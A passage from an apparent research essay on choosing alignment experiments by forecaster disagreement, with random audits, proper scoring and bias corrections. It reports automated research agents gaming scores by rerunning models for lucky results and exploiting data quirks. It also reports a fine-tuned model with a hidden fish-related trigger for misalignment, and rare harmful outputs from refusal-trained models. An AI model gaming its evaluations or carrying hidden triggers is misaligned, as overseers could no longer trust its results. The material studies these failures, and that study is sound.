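| Drawn at random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
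| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative because if five models respond in very different ways and the judges object to every response, the fault is probably in the rules. Under OpenAI's spec, models should assume that users mean well, but the spec also restricts dangerous information. When a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, any answer may break one rule or the other. The judges flagged all five answers about five times as often in scenarios with high disagreement between OpenAI models as in random scenarios. The rate was 0.7% where these models disagreed least and 9.7% where they disagreed most.

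These rates depend heavily on the judges, who agreed with one another on only about 70% of answers. If one judge's objection is enough, the 9.7% rate rises to 49.4%. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained no false statements, while another considered the omissions a failure of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues use such splits to find wording that needs to be clearer.

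This is the closest published case to a measured gain over random choice, but the disagreement was in the models' behaviour rather than in predictions. The models' answers were the results of the experiment, so the group had to run every scenario on all twelve models before measuring how much they disagreed on it. With forecasts, researchers can measure disagreement before running the experiment.

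Models can also behave differently when predictors agree. If every predictor already knows that one model refuses a kind of request and another complies, all the forecasts will be right and nobody will learn anything from the experiment. All twelve models might also refuse a request that half the predictors expected them to accept. The behavioural score would then be zero, although the result was informative. For a single request, running the models takes so little effort that forecasts are hardly worth collecting. But comparing behaviour cannot help researchers choose between experiments that each require a new training run.

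Comparing behaviour also misses faults that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because the spec tells models to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Someone else could defend the refusal by citing the spec's principles on factual accuracy, so the spec contains a conflict that a search limited to high-disagreement scenarios would have missed.

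### Which comparisons to show human raters

In alignment research, selection by disagreement between predictions has the longest history in learning from human preferences. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. Instead, a person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and said which was better. The researchers fitted a reward model, a neural network that predicts these judgements, and trained the agent to do what the model rated highly.

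Christiano et al. (2017) fitted several reward models, each to a different random sample of the same human preference judgements. To choose the next question, their program drew a large number of pairs of clips and had every reward model predict which clip the person would prefer. It then asked the person about the pairs on which the predictions had the highest variance.

Christiano and colleagues tested selection by disagreement by replacing it with random choice and leaving everything else the same. In some tasks, the agent performed worse with selection by disagreement. The judgements in this test came from a program that had access to the true score, so human error cannot explain the result. The reward models may have disagreed most about odd clips that mattered little to the final behaviour, a weakness that Bickford Smith's group later found in BALD. Christiano and colleagues called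 their rule a crude approximation and thought that choosing questions by their expected value of information would be better.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that choosing by disagreement among language reward models did not beat random choice. The models' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their actual error.

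Recent studies conflict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random choice when training four language models of up to seven billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. Active selection picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs of responses for which the model's implied preference was strongest. Compared with random choice, it produced little or no improvement in how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

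Selection did help in one fragile case. When Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless on randomly chosen pairs, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points on average under two of the judges, and the results varied hugely between runs. When they used selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed. Their rule relies on the uncertainty of a single model, much like maximum entropy sampling, so the study provides little evidence about selection by a committee.

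*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses a committee of reward models, with favourable results. The language model being trained generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the best one. Prompts with high vote entropy go to an "oracle", which stands in for a human rater. For the other prompts, the committee labels a pair of responses itself. The method also discards pairs with high outcome noise, but removing this filter made only a small difference.

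In the most useful comparison, the baseline sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random. Across three runs with a one-billion-parameter model, selection by disagreement had a higher average win rate against the original model at every budget where both methods were tested. It also did better overall in each of the three runs, which would happen one time in eight if the choice of prompts made no difference. In a separate test with an outside judge, the full method clearly beat its closest earlier competitor on one of three models and nearly tied with it on the other two, while using 30% to 40% fewer oracle labels.

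The oracle was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question, and it also judged the win rates. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that real human feedback is noisier. Noise could matter a good deal, because inconsistent labels would then cause some of the disagreement within the committee.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reduction in labels. The method, developed at Google DeepMind, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. It includes a network that models uncertainty about the reward and a rule for choosing informative questions, but it also updates the models as labels arrive and adds a small positive adjustment to each training signal. The tenfold reduction is the combined effect of these changes, so it does not show how much the choice of questions contributed.

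AERO saves labels by trusting the committee wherever its members agree, but they can all share the same error. Training can make this problem worse because it searches for responses that score highly. In an analysis by Afrin and Shihab, the upper limit on the quality lost by picking the best-scoring of $K$ responses grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, so the limit is about 1.7 times as high for 1,000 responses as for 10.

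None of these results transfers directly to choosing experiments. In the 2017 study, people took three to five seconds on average to answer a question, and AERO used up to 31,500 labels in a training run. A safety team may have to choose five experiments from a list of a hundred, when each takes weeks to run. A good rule can improve more on random choice when there are many more candidates than can be tested, as it did in Guo's larger simulation, but the team would also have far fewer results to correct a bad committee.

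### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents that run their own experiments could easily apply a disagreement rule, since they can produce hundreds of forecasts and results. The agents in two 2026 studies instead try to raise a measured score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model performs no better than its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as it can. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

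Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the humans.

A second study did not find this benefit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten measurable failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Giving each agent on a team a different starting idea from human researchers did not improve the results, and teams that explored a wider range of methods did not score higher. All the agents could read the same literature survey, which may have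 influenced them more than their starting ideas did.

Even agents with varied starting points are not a committee in the sense used here, because nobody compares their forecasts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent ranks a few candidate methods, trains the model with the top-ranked one for about 30 minutes and receives a score. It posts the result to a forum that the other agents read, then starts again. Picking the top-ranked method is close to choosing by highest expected score, which did worse than random choice when Guo's program had to identify an explanation.

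Chen and colleagues wanted their agents to fix failures and did not ask them for explanations. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

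This kind of search finds methods that work on the chosen measures, but it doesn't always show why they work. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Such a model might have learned to judge claims on the evidence or to resist whatever the user says. If the users in a benchmark are always wrong, both explanations predict a better score. They predict different behaviour when a user corrects a real mistake, but an agent trying to raise its score has no reason to test this.

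The agents' methods also became more complex over time. Later methods scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker or reversed. Some of the added parts may therefore not have improved the scores. Unseen benchmarks and audits can expose a method that works only on the original tests, but they do not identify which parts of a method improve its score.

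Not knowing why a method works becomes a problem when researchers want to use it elsewhere. The best method from Anthropic's first study scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two tasks the agents had not worked on. But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. Anthropic suggests the trial may have been too limited, since it tested one idea with a simple scoring method. Anthropic also notes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. An experiment to distinguish between these explanations would be useful to Anthropic, but it would not have raised the agents' scores.

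Searching for a high score also rewards luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in two thirds of these the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a better result. If a score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the model's true level. A disagreement rule would give such a rerun a score of zero if the predictors already agreed about the model's true level.

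Choosing by score makes sense when a failure has good benchmarks and the aim is to reduce it. But Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. The agents then have nothing to optimise, and researchers need another way to decide what to test.

### Whether AI models can list the right experiments

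All these methods depend on which experiments are in the candidate pool. In August 2026, researchers tested whether AI models could propose the experiments that human alignment researchers had run. They took four recent papers and hid everything except the main finding. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI then made four attempts per paper, proposing up to 64 follow-up experiments each time. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal matched a hidden experiment. A match required the same change to the set-up and a comparable measurement, regardless of the predicted result.

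| Subject of the paper | Hidden experiments | Found by the best single model, on average | Found by all models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a model spec before fine-tuning | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Whether models notice that someone else wrote part of their answer | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Text about AI in pretraining data | 9 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Misalignment that appears only after certain cues | 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

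The figures in the third row leave out two models that the researchers suspected had seen the paper. Results varied more between papers than between models. No model was best on every paper, and newer models did not consistently do better than older ones.

The fourth paper extends the work on emergent misalignment. Its main finding is that models fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes seem aligned in standard tests but give misaligned answers when a prompt mentions fish or the sea. The two hidden experiments that the proposing models found are natural next steps, such as changing the proportion of poisonous recipes. The other five concern inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour so that the model will not show it without such a prompt. Seven models made up to 1,792 proposals between them and never suggested any of these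 five.

The researchers then revealed one of these experiments to three of the models. In about a quarter of runs, the models proposed the most closely related experiment, but they never proposed the two that required the most insight. Adding more models of the same kind to a committee might therefore add few of the missing experiments to the pool. Disagreement among the models can't reveal an experiment that they all fail to propose, just as it can't reveal an error that all their forecasts share.

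A commenter who was working on a similar test objected that the researchers' check for memorised papers had given impossible results, such as flagging a model released in October 2025 as having memorised a paper that came out in December. The researchers acknowledged that the check was poor and tried asking models to name each paper's authors instead. The commenter replied that it would be better to ask what the models remembered of the contents. The researchers and the commenter both doubted that memorisation had affected the results. The commenter was more concerned that the test used only four papers and few attempts per model, and that better prompts might have produced better proposals.

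The commenter also questioned the assumption that most papers consist of a main finding and the experiments needed to support it. Authors can often continue in several reasonable directions, so a model may propose good research that does not match the paper. The researchers accept this point in part. For the paper on cues, the models suggested reversing the recipes so that only those without fish were poisonous, and asking a tester who had not seen the training data to find the trigger. The researchers considered both ideas worthwhile, but the test gave no credit for them. The test therefore measures how well models predict particular authors' choices, and a low score does not show that the models proposed poor experiments.

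## A selection procedure that also tests agreement

A disagreement rule never selects an experiment on which all the predictors agree, so the procedure below reserves part of the budget for such experiments. It combines methods from statistics, machine learning and forecasting but is not an established protocol, and each team should adjust how it divides the budget to suit its own problem.

1. Write down the decision that the results should inform, and exactly what each experiment will measure.
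2. Collect forecasts from each predictor separately, before anyone runs an experiment.
3. Score every candidate by its expected information gain and by its value per unit of cost.
4. Run a batch that includes random audits and attempts to break the consensus.
5. Update the weights of the hypotheses, score the predictors, and check whether any result surprised all of them.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no available experiment is worth its cost.

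Suppose a team studies emergent misalignment and must decide whether to spend the next year on repairing models after fine-tuning or on changing what goes into pretraining. It has 200 candidate experiments and can run 20. The predictors disagree noticeably about 40 of the candidates and nearly agree about the other 160.

| Experiments | How the team chooses them | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
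| 12 | Highest information gain as a group | Which of the listed hypotheses is best |
| 5 | At random from the 160 agreed candidates | How often the predictors agree on a wrong forecast |
| 3 | Proposals from people asked to break the consensus | Errors that somebody already suspects |

### Agreeing on the question and collecting forecasts

The team might measure the percentage of misaligned answers to a fixed set of questions, averaged over ten fine-tuning runs and graded by a named AI judge. It also needs to decide in advance how large an error makes a forecast wrong, for example more than 10 percentage points, because otherwise nobody can say whether an audit has failed. For yes-or-no results, even outcomes correctly given a probability of 0.95 will fail to occur one time in twenty on average.

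A vague description can lead people or models to run different experiments for the same candidate. Bansal and colleagues had two AI models each implement the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results differed by at most a quarter of the typical spread. Ideas that specified exact settings gave the same result whichever model wrote the code. Some of the large differences came from open-ended ideas, such as those that did not specify which additional data to use.

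People with opposing theories can help write the descriptions. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Isik and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 teams that brought together neuroscientists with conflicting views to identify where their predictions differed and plan tests. Some teams found that their dispute was largely about the meaning of a word. Many found that both sides could read the same evidence as support for their own theory. Opposing sides should therefore agree beforehand on which results would count against each theory.

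They should have this discussion before they forecast, and keep their forecasts private until everyone has submitted. Otherwise a predictor may shift their forecast towards a respected colleague's, and the team will mistake one opinion for several. AI predictors should also see the experiment's code if it exists. When Bansal and colleagues removed the code from the prompt, the three strongest models forecast less accurately, although most of the differences were within the margin of error.

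### Choosing the twelve disputed experiments

The team has to weigh an experiment's expected information gain against the time it takes. Suppose a pretraining comparison has an expected gain of 0.48 bits and takes 12 days, while a fine-tuning experiment has an expected gain of 0.30 bits and takes two. The fine-tuning experiment gives 0.15 bits a day and the pretraining comparison 0.04, so the team would normally run the fine-tuning experiment first. An interpretability study with an expected gain of 0.35 bits in one day has a higher rate than either, but the team should drop it if every possible result would lead to the same decision. If the team can assign a numerical value to each outcome, it can rank experiments by the value of information instead of bits.

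Taking the twelve highest scores is usually a mistake, because several of them may answer the same question. For example, three equally trusted predictors might give these forecasts:

| Experiment | Forecasts | Information gain alone, in bits | Added after the first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, insecure code | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.48 | – |
| Base model, slightly different insecure code | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
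| Model trained on bad medical advice | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two insecure-code experiments have the highest scores, but together they provide only 0.68 bits. The first and last experiments together provide 0.83 bits because the medical experiment distinguishes between two predictors that the base model experiment does not.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, extend the disagreement score to a joint score for all the results of a batch. There are about six billion billion ways to choose 12 experiments from 200, so they build the batch greedily. They pick the best single experiment, then repeatedly add whichever candidate raises the joint score most, which takes 2,334 calculations in this example. The amount a candidate adds to the score never increases as the batch grows, so the greedy batch has at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible joint score.

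Kirsch and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. When they added two slightly noisy copies of every image to the pool and requested labels ten at a time, choosing the images with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still did well. Without the copies, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and choosing by individual scores needed 250. A pool of experiments written by AI models could easily contain as many near-duplicates.

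The number of possible joint results grows exponentially with the size of the batch. Twelve yes-or-no experiments have 4,096, which is manageable, but twelve experiments with ten possible results each have a trillion. Kirsch and colleagues estimate the score from random samples in such cases. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) gives an approximation that needs less computation for large batches.

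If time allows, the team should run the twelve experiments in smaller groups and recalculate the scores after each group. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a simulated system with eight mechanisms. A rule that picked the experiment with the largest raw differences between models found the best next experiment in 2% of trials. A rule based on expected information gain, which accounts for what earlier experiments have settled, found it in 63%. With only two mechanisms, the rules did equally well.

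### Five random audits

The audits estimate how often the predictors are wrong when they agree. If 10% of the agreed forecasts are wrong, the probability that $n$ audits find at least one error is

$$1-0.9^n$$

Five audits have a 0.41 chance of catching a problem that affects one agreed forecast in ten, and 20 audits have a 0.88 chance. Drawing the audits from only 160 candidates raises both chances slightly.

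Finding no errors is weak evidence that there are none. If $n$ audits find no errors, the highest error rate $p$ compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, $p$ is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication and might conclude that it never happens. The error rate could be as high as 9.5% after thirty audits without an error, and 45% after five, so a team should combine its audits over several rounds.

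The 45% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. Suppose the team expects about 10% of agreed forecasts to be wrong and gives this expectation as much weight as ten audits (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9). Five clean audits then lower the expected error rate to 7%, while one failure in five raises it to 13%.

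### Rare errors and attempts to break the consensus

Random audits are unlikely to catch a single catastrophic error unless they cover most of the agreed forecasts. If one of the 160 agreed forecasts is catastrophically wrong, five random audits have a 3% chance of including it, and the team would need 152 audits for a 95% chance.

Even an audit of the right experiment may miss the failure if the model shows it only rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests that they had been trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

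They also found a way to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The same number of ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such answer.

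Other methods extrapolate from common cases to rare ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This lets researchers forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models that researchers can only query. The method also identifies the kinds of prompt that produce the worst behaviour.

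All these methods require someone to specify the behaviour of concern, which is why the budget includes the last three experiments. The team shows the agreed forecasts to several people and asks each to propose an experiment that they expect to contradict one of the forecasts, and to explain why. Their proposals need not come from the list of 200. People with different evidence are better choices than colleagues who merely agree to argue the other side. The team could pay a bonus when a proposal succeeds, but it must leave these experiments out of its estimate of the error rate, because people chose them hoping the forecasts would fail.

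### Scoring the predictors

After the results arrive, the team scores each predictor's forecasts. It should use a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives predictors no reason to report anything but what they believe. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, $S(P,Q)$ is the average reward for reporting the forecast $P$ if results follow the distribution $Q$. The rule is proper if

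$$S(Q,Q)\ge S(P,Q)$$

for every $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P=Q$.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the reward is the probability the predictor gave to the actual result. A predictor that believes the probability of a yes is 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.58 if it reports 0.7, but 0.70 if it reports 1, so the rule encourages exaggeration.

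The Brier score, which is a penalty, does not have this problem. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a yes is 1 and a no is 0. If a predictor believes $q$ and reports $p$, its expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $p=q$. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, is also strictly proper. Under Bayes' rule, a predictor whose total logarithmic score is 3 bits higher than another's gains a factor of 8 in relative weight. But a single forecast of 0 for something that happens gives a score of minus infinity, so a team using this score should not accept forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

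Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only if the predictors forecast the same events, because some events are harder to predict than others. A predictor that skipped the difficult experiments would look better than it is. Meteorologists often try to correct for difficulty by dividing a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. These skill scores are generally not proper, so a forecaster can gain by misreporting. For the Brier score, that gain becomes negligible over many forecasts, but 20 experiments are not many. It is safer to have every predictor forecast every experiment and to compare the ordinary scores.

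The predictors should also be given the new results before the next round. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* tested this in an automated search with 24 experiments to choose. Giving the model past results from the same setting at the start raised the best improvement found by 15.8% on average, and giving it results from other settings raised it by 11.6%. The records of past results need to describe the set-up before each change. In one case, a simple method that looked for similar past experiments predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve a model, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the model's training already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse.

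### Correcting for how the team chose

The 20 results are not a representative sample of the pool. Suppose the committee's average squared error is 0.25 on the 40 disputed experiments and 0.05 on the 160 agreed ones, or 0.09 overall. A plain average over 12 disputed experiments and 5 audits would be 0.19, more than twice the true value.

If the team drew the 12 at random from the 40, it can correct this by letting each disputed result stand for 40/12 = 3.3 experiments and each audit for 160/5 = 32. The weighted average is then 0.09 again. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for the more common case in which researchers pick experiments one at a time and the probabilities change after each result. If the pool has $N$ candidates, the team runs $M$ of them, and the rule picked the $m$-th with probability $q_m$, the weight of that result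 is

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

When experiments are chosen purely at random, every weight is 1. Otherwise, the more likely the rule was to pick an experiment, the smaller that experiment's weight.

The correction works only if every candidate has some chance of selection. If a rule can never pick certain candidates, the estimate counts the committee's error on them as zero. With a rule that selects only for disagreement, even the corrected estimate would therefore treat the committee's forecasts as perfect wherever its members agree.

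Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random with a small probability and otherwise taking the highest-scoring candidate. But if a team picks 20 of 200 candidates this way and chooses at random a quarter of the time, a top-scoring pick has a weight of at most 0.10, while any other pick has a weight of nearly 4. The estimate then depends almost entirely on about five random picks. The team can make better use of the other results if the probability of selection rises gradually with the score. It has to leave the three consensus-breaking experiments out of the calculation, because nobody knows how likely anyone was to propose them.

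These weights are more useful for measuring accuracy than for training predictors. Farquhar and colleagues found that they improved simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or harmful when used to train neural networks. For measurement, *Active Testing* (2021) reports much more precise estimates of a model's error than random selection gives with the same number of labels. *Generative Active Testing* (2026), which is about evaluating language models, cites the weights as an established method.

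### Results that surprise every predictor

If every predictor gave the observed result a low probability, the team should suspect misspecification. Updating by Bayes' rule alone will not reveal this, so the team also has to check the probability that the committee as a whole gave to the result.

The threshold must account for the number of experiments. If each of 20 experiments has a 5% chance of producing such a surprise when the committee is right, there is a 64% chance of at least one surprise. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% per experiment reduces this to about 5%. Smaller surprises can also be evidence against the committee when taken together. If all the predictors gave 0.9 to the expected result in each of ten experiments, and four turned out otherwise, a correct committee would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

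The team should first look for a bug or a grading mistake and repeat the experiment. If the result holds up, it can ask for new explanations. The team can also prepare for such results by including a "something else" hypothesis in the committee from the start. Suppose this hypothesis has a weight of 5% and always forecasts 0.5. If a result occurs that all the other hypotheses gave a probability of 0.01, the weight of "something else" rises to 72%. The number is rough, since a forecast of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the team can now see the problem in the weights after applying Bayes' rule.

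### When to stop

The team can stop choosing by disagreement when one hypothesis has nearly all the weight, or when no remaining result could change its decision. Two hypotheses may also have equal weight but make the same forecast for every remaining candidate experiment. Running more of these experiments will not help distinguish them, so if the two hypotheses recommend different decisions, someone has to design a new one.

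Shah and Kartik describe a program that makes such judgements explicit. It starts with a list of models and identifies the mechanisms on which they differ. After each experiment, it calculates which combinations of these mechanisms the data leave undetermined, and it marks the question as resolved when none remain. Shah and Kartik prove that an experiment reduces the number of undetermined combinations only to the extent that it acts on them. If no available experiment acts on these combinations, none can distinguish the remaining models.

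The model that wins the dispute may still be wrong, so the program also measures how badly the best model fits the data. If the misfit exceeds a threshold, the program names no winner and withdraws any earlier choice. Shah and Kartik tested this on simulated data about how the body processes a drug, using three mechanisms that were missing from the list of models. In each case, the program named a winner in the first two rounds and later withdrew it. It kept its choice in a fourth case, which the listed models could explain.

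A measure based on the uncertainty of the best model's predictions raised no alarm in any of the four cases, because a wrong model can still make predictions with low uncertainty. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, however. With a slightly higher one, the program missed one of the three bad fits, and with an even higher one, it missed all three.

They also applied the check to 40 claims of success from A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory. It flagged all 4 claims that a later manual analysis had found inconclusive and 4 of the 36 that the analysis had confirmed. Both tests are small, and alignment experiments rarely have models precise enough for this kind of fit. But a team can still record how large a misfit would make it reject all its hypotheses.

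Agreement among the predictors is not a reason to stop the audits, because once no disputed experiments remain, the main thing left to discover may be errors the predictors share.

### Are the audits a waste?

One objection is that the five audits take the place of five experiments whose results the predictors disagree about. Experiments may take weeks, and most audits will only confirm what the predictors already agree on.

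Running some agreed experiments in place of disputed ones loses less information than it seems to, because disputed experiments have diminishing returns. With three equally trusted predictors, the team can learn at most 1.58 bits about which is right, however many experiments it runs. After twelve well-chosen experiments, a thirteenth may add very little. Including the "something else" hypothesis in the committee also raises an agreed experiment's score above zero, to 0.09 bits when the other hypotheses all forecast 0.99. All of these experiments have the same score, so choosing among them at random is reasonable.

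Audits can also be worth a lot to a decision. Suppose that the team plans to rely on the agreed forecasts without testing them. There is an 8% chance that the committee is unreliable and 30% of these forecasts are wrong, and otherwise only 1% are. Relying on an unreliable committee costs 100, and checking everything thoroughly costs 10. Without audits, the team relies on the committee, with an expected loss of 8. If it runs audits and checks thoroughly after any failure, the expected loss falls:

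| Audits | Expected loss | Value of the audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | – |
| 1 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

Five audits are worth 5.5 before subtracting the resources they use, and another five add only 0.6. If the chance of an unreliable committee were 1% instead of 8%, five audits would be worth less than 0.3, and the objection would probably be right. Audits are worthless if the team would do the same thing whether or not the agreed forecasts were correct. They are most useful when the predictors have little track record on similar experiments and the team is about to act on their agreement.
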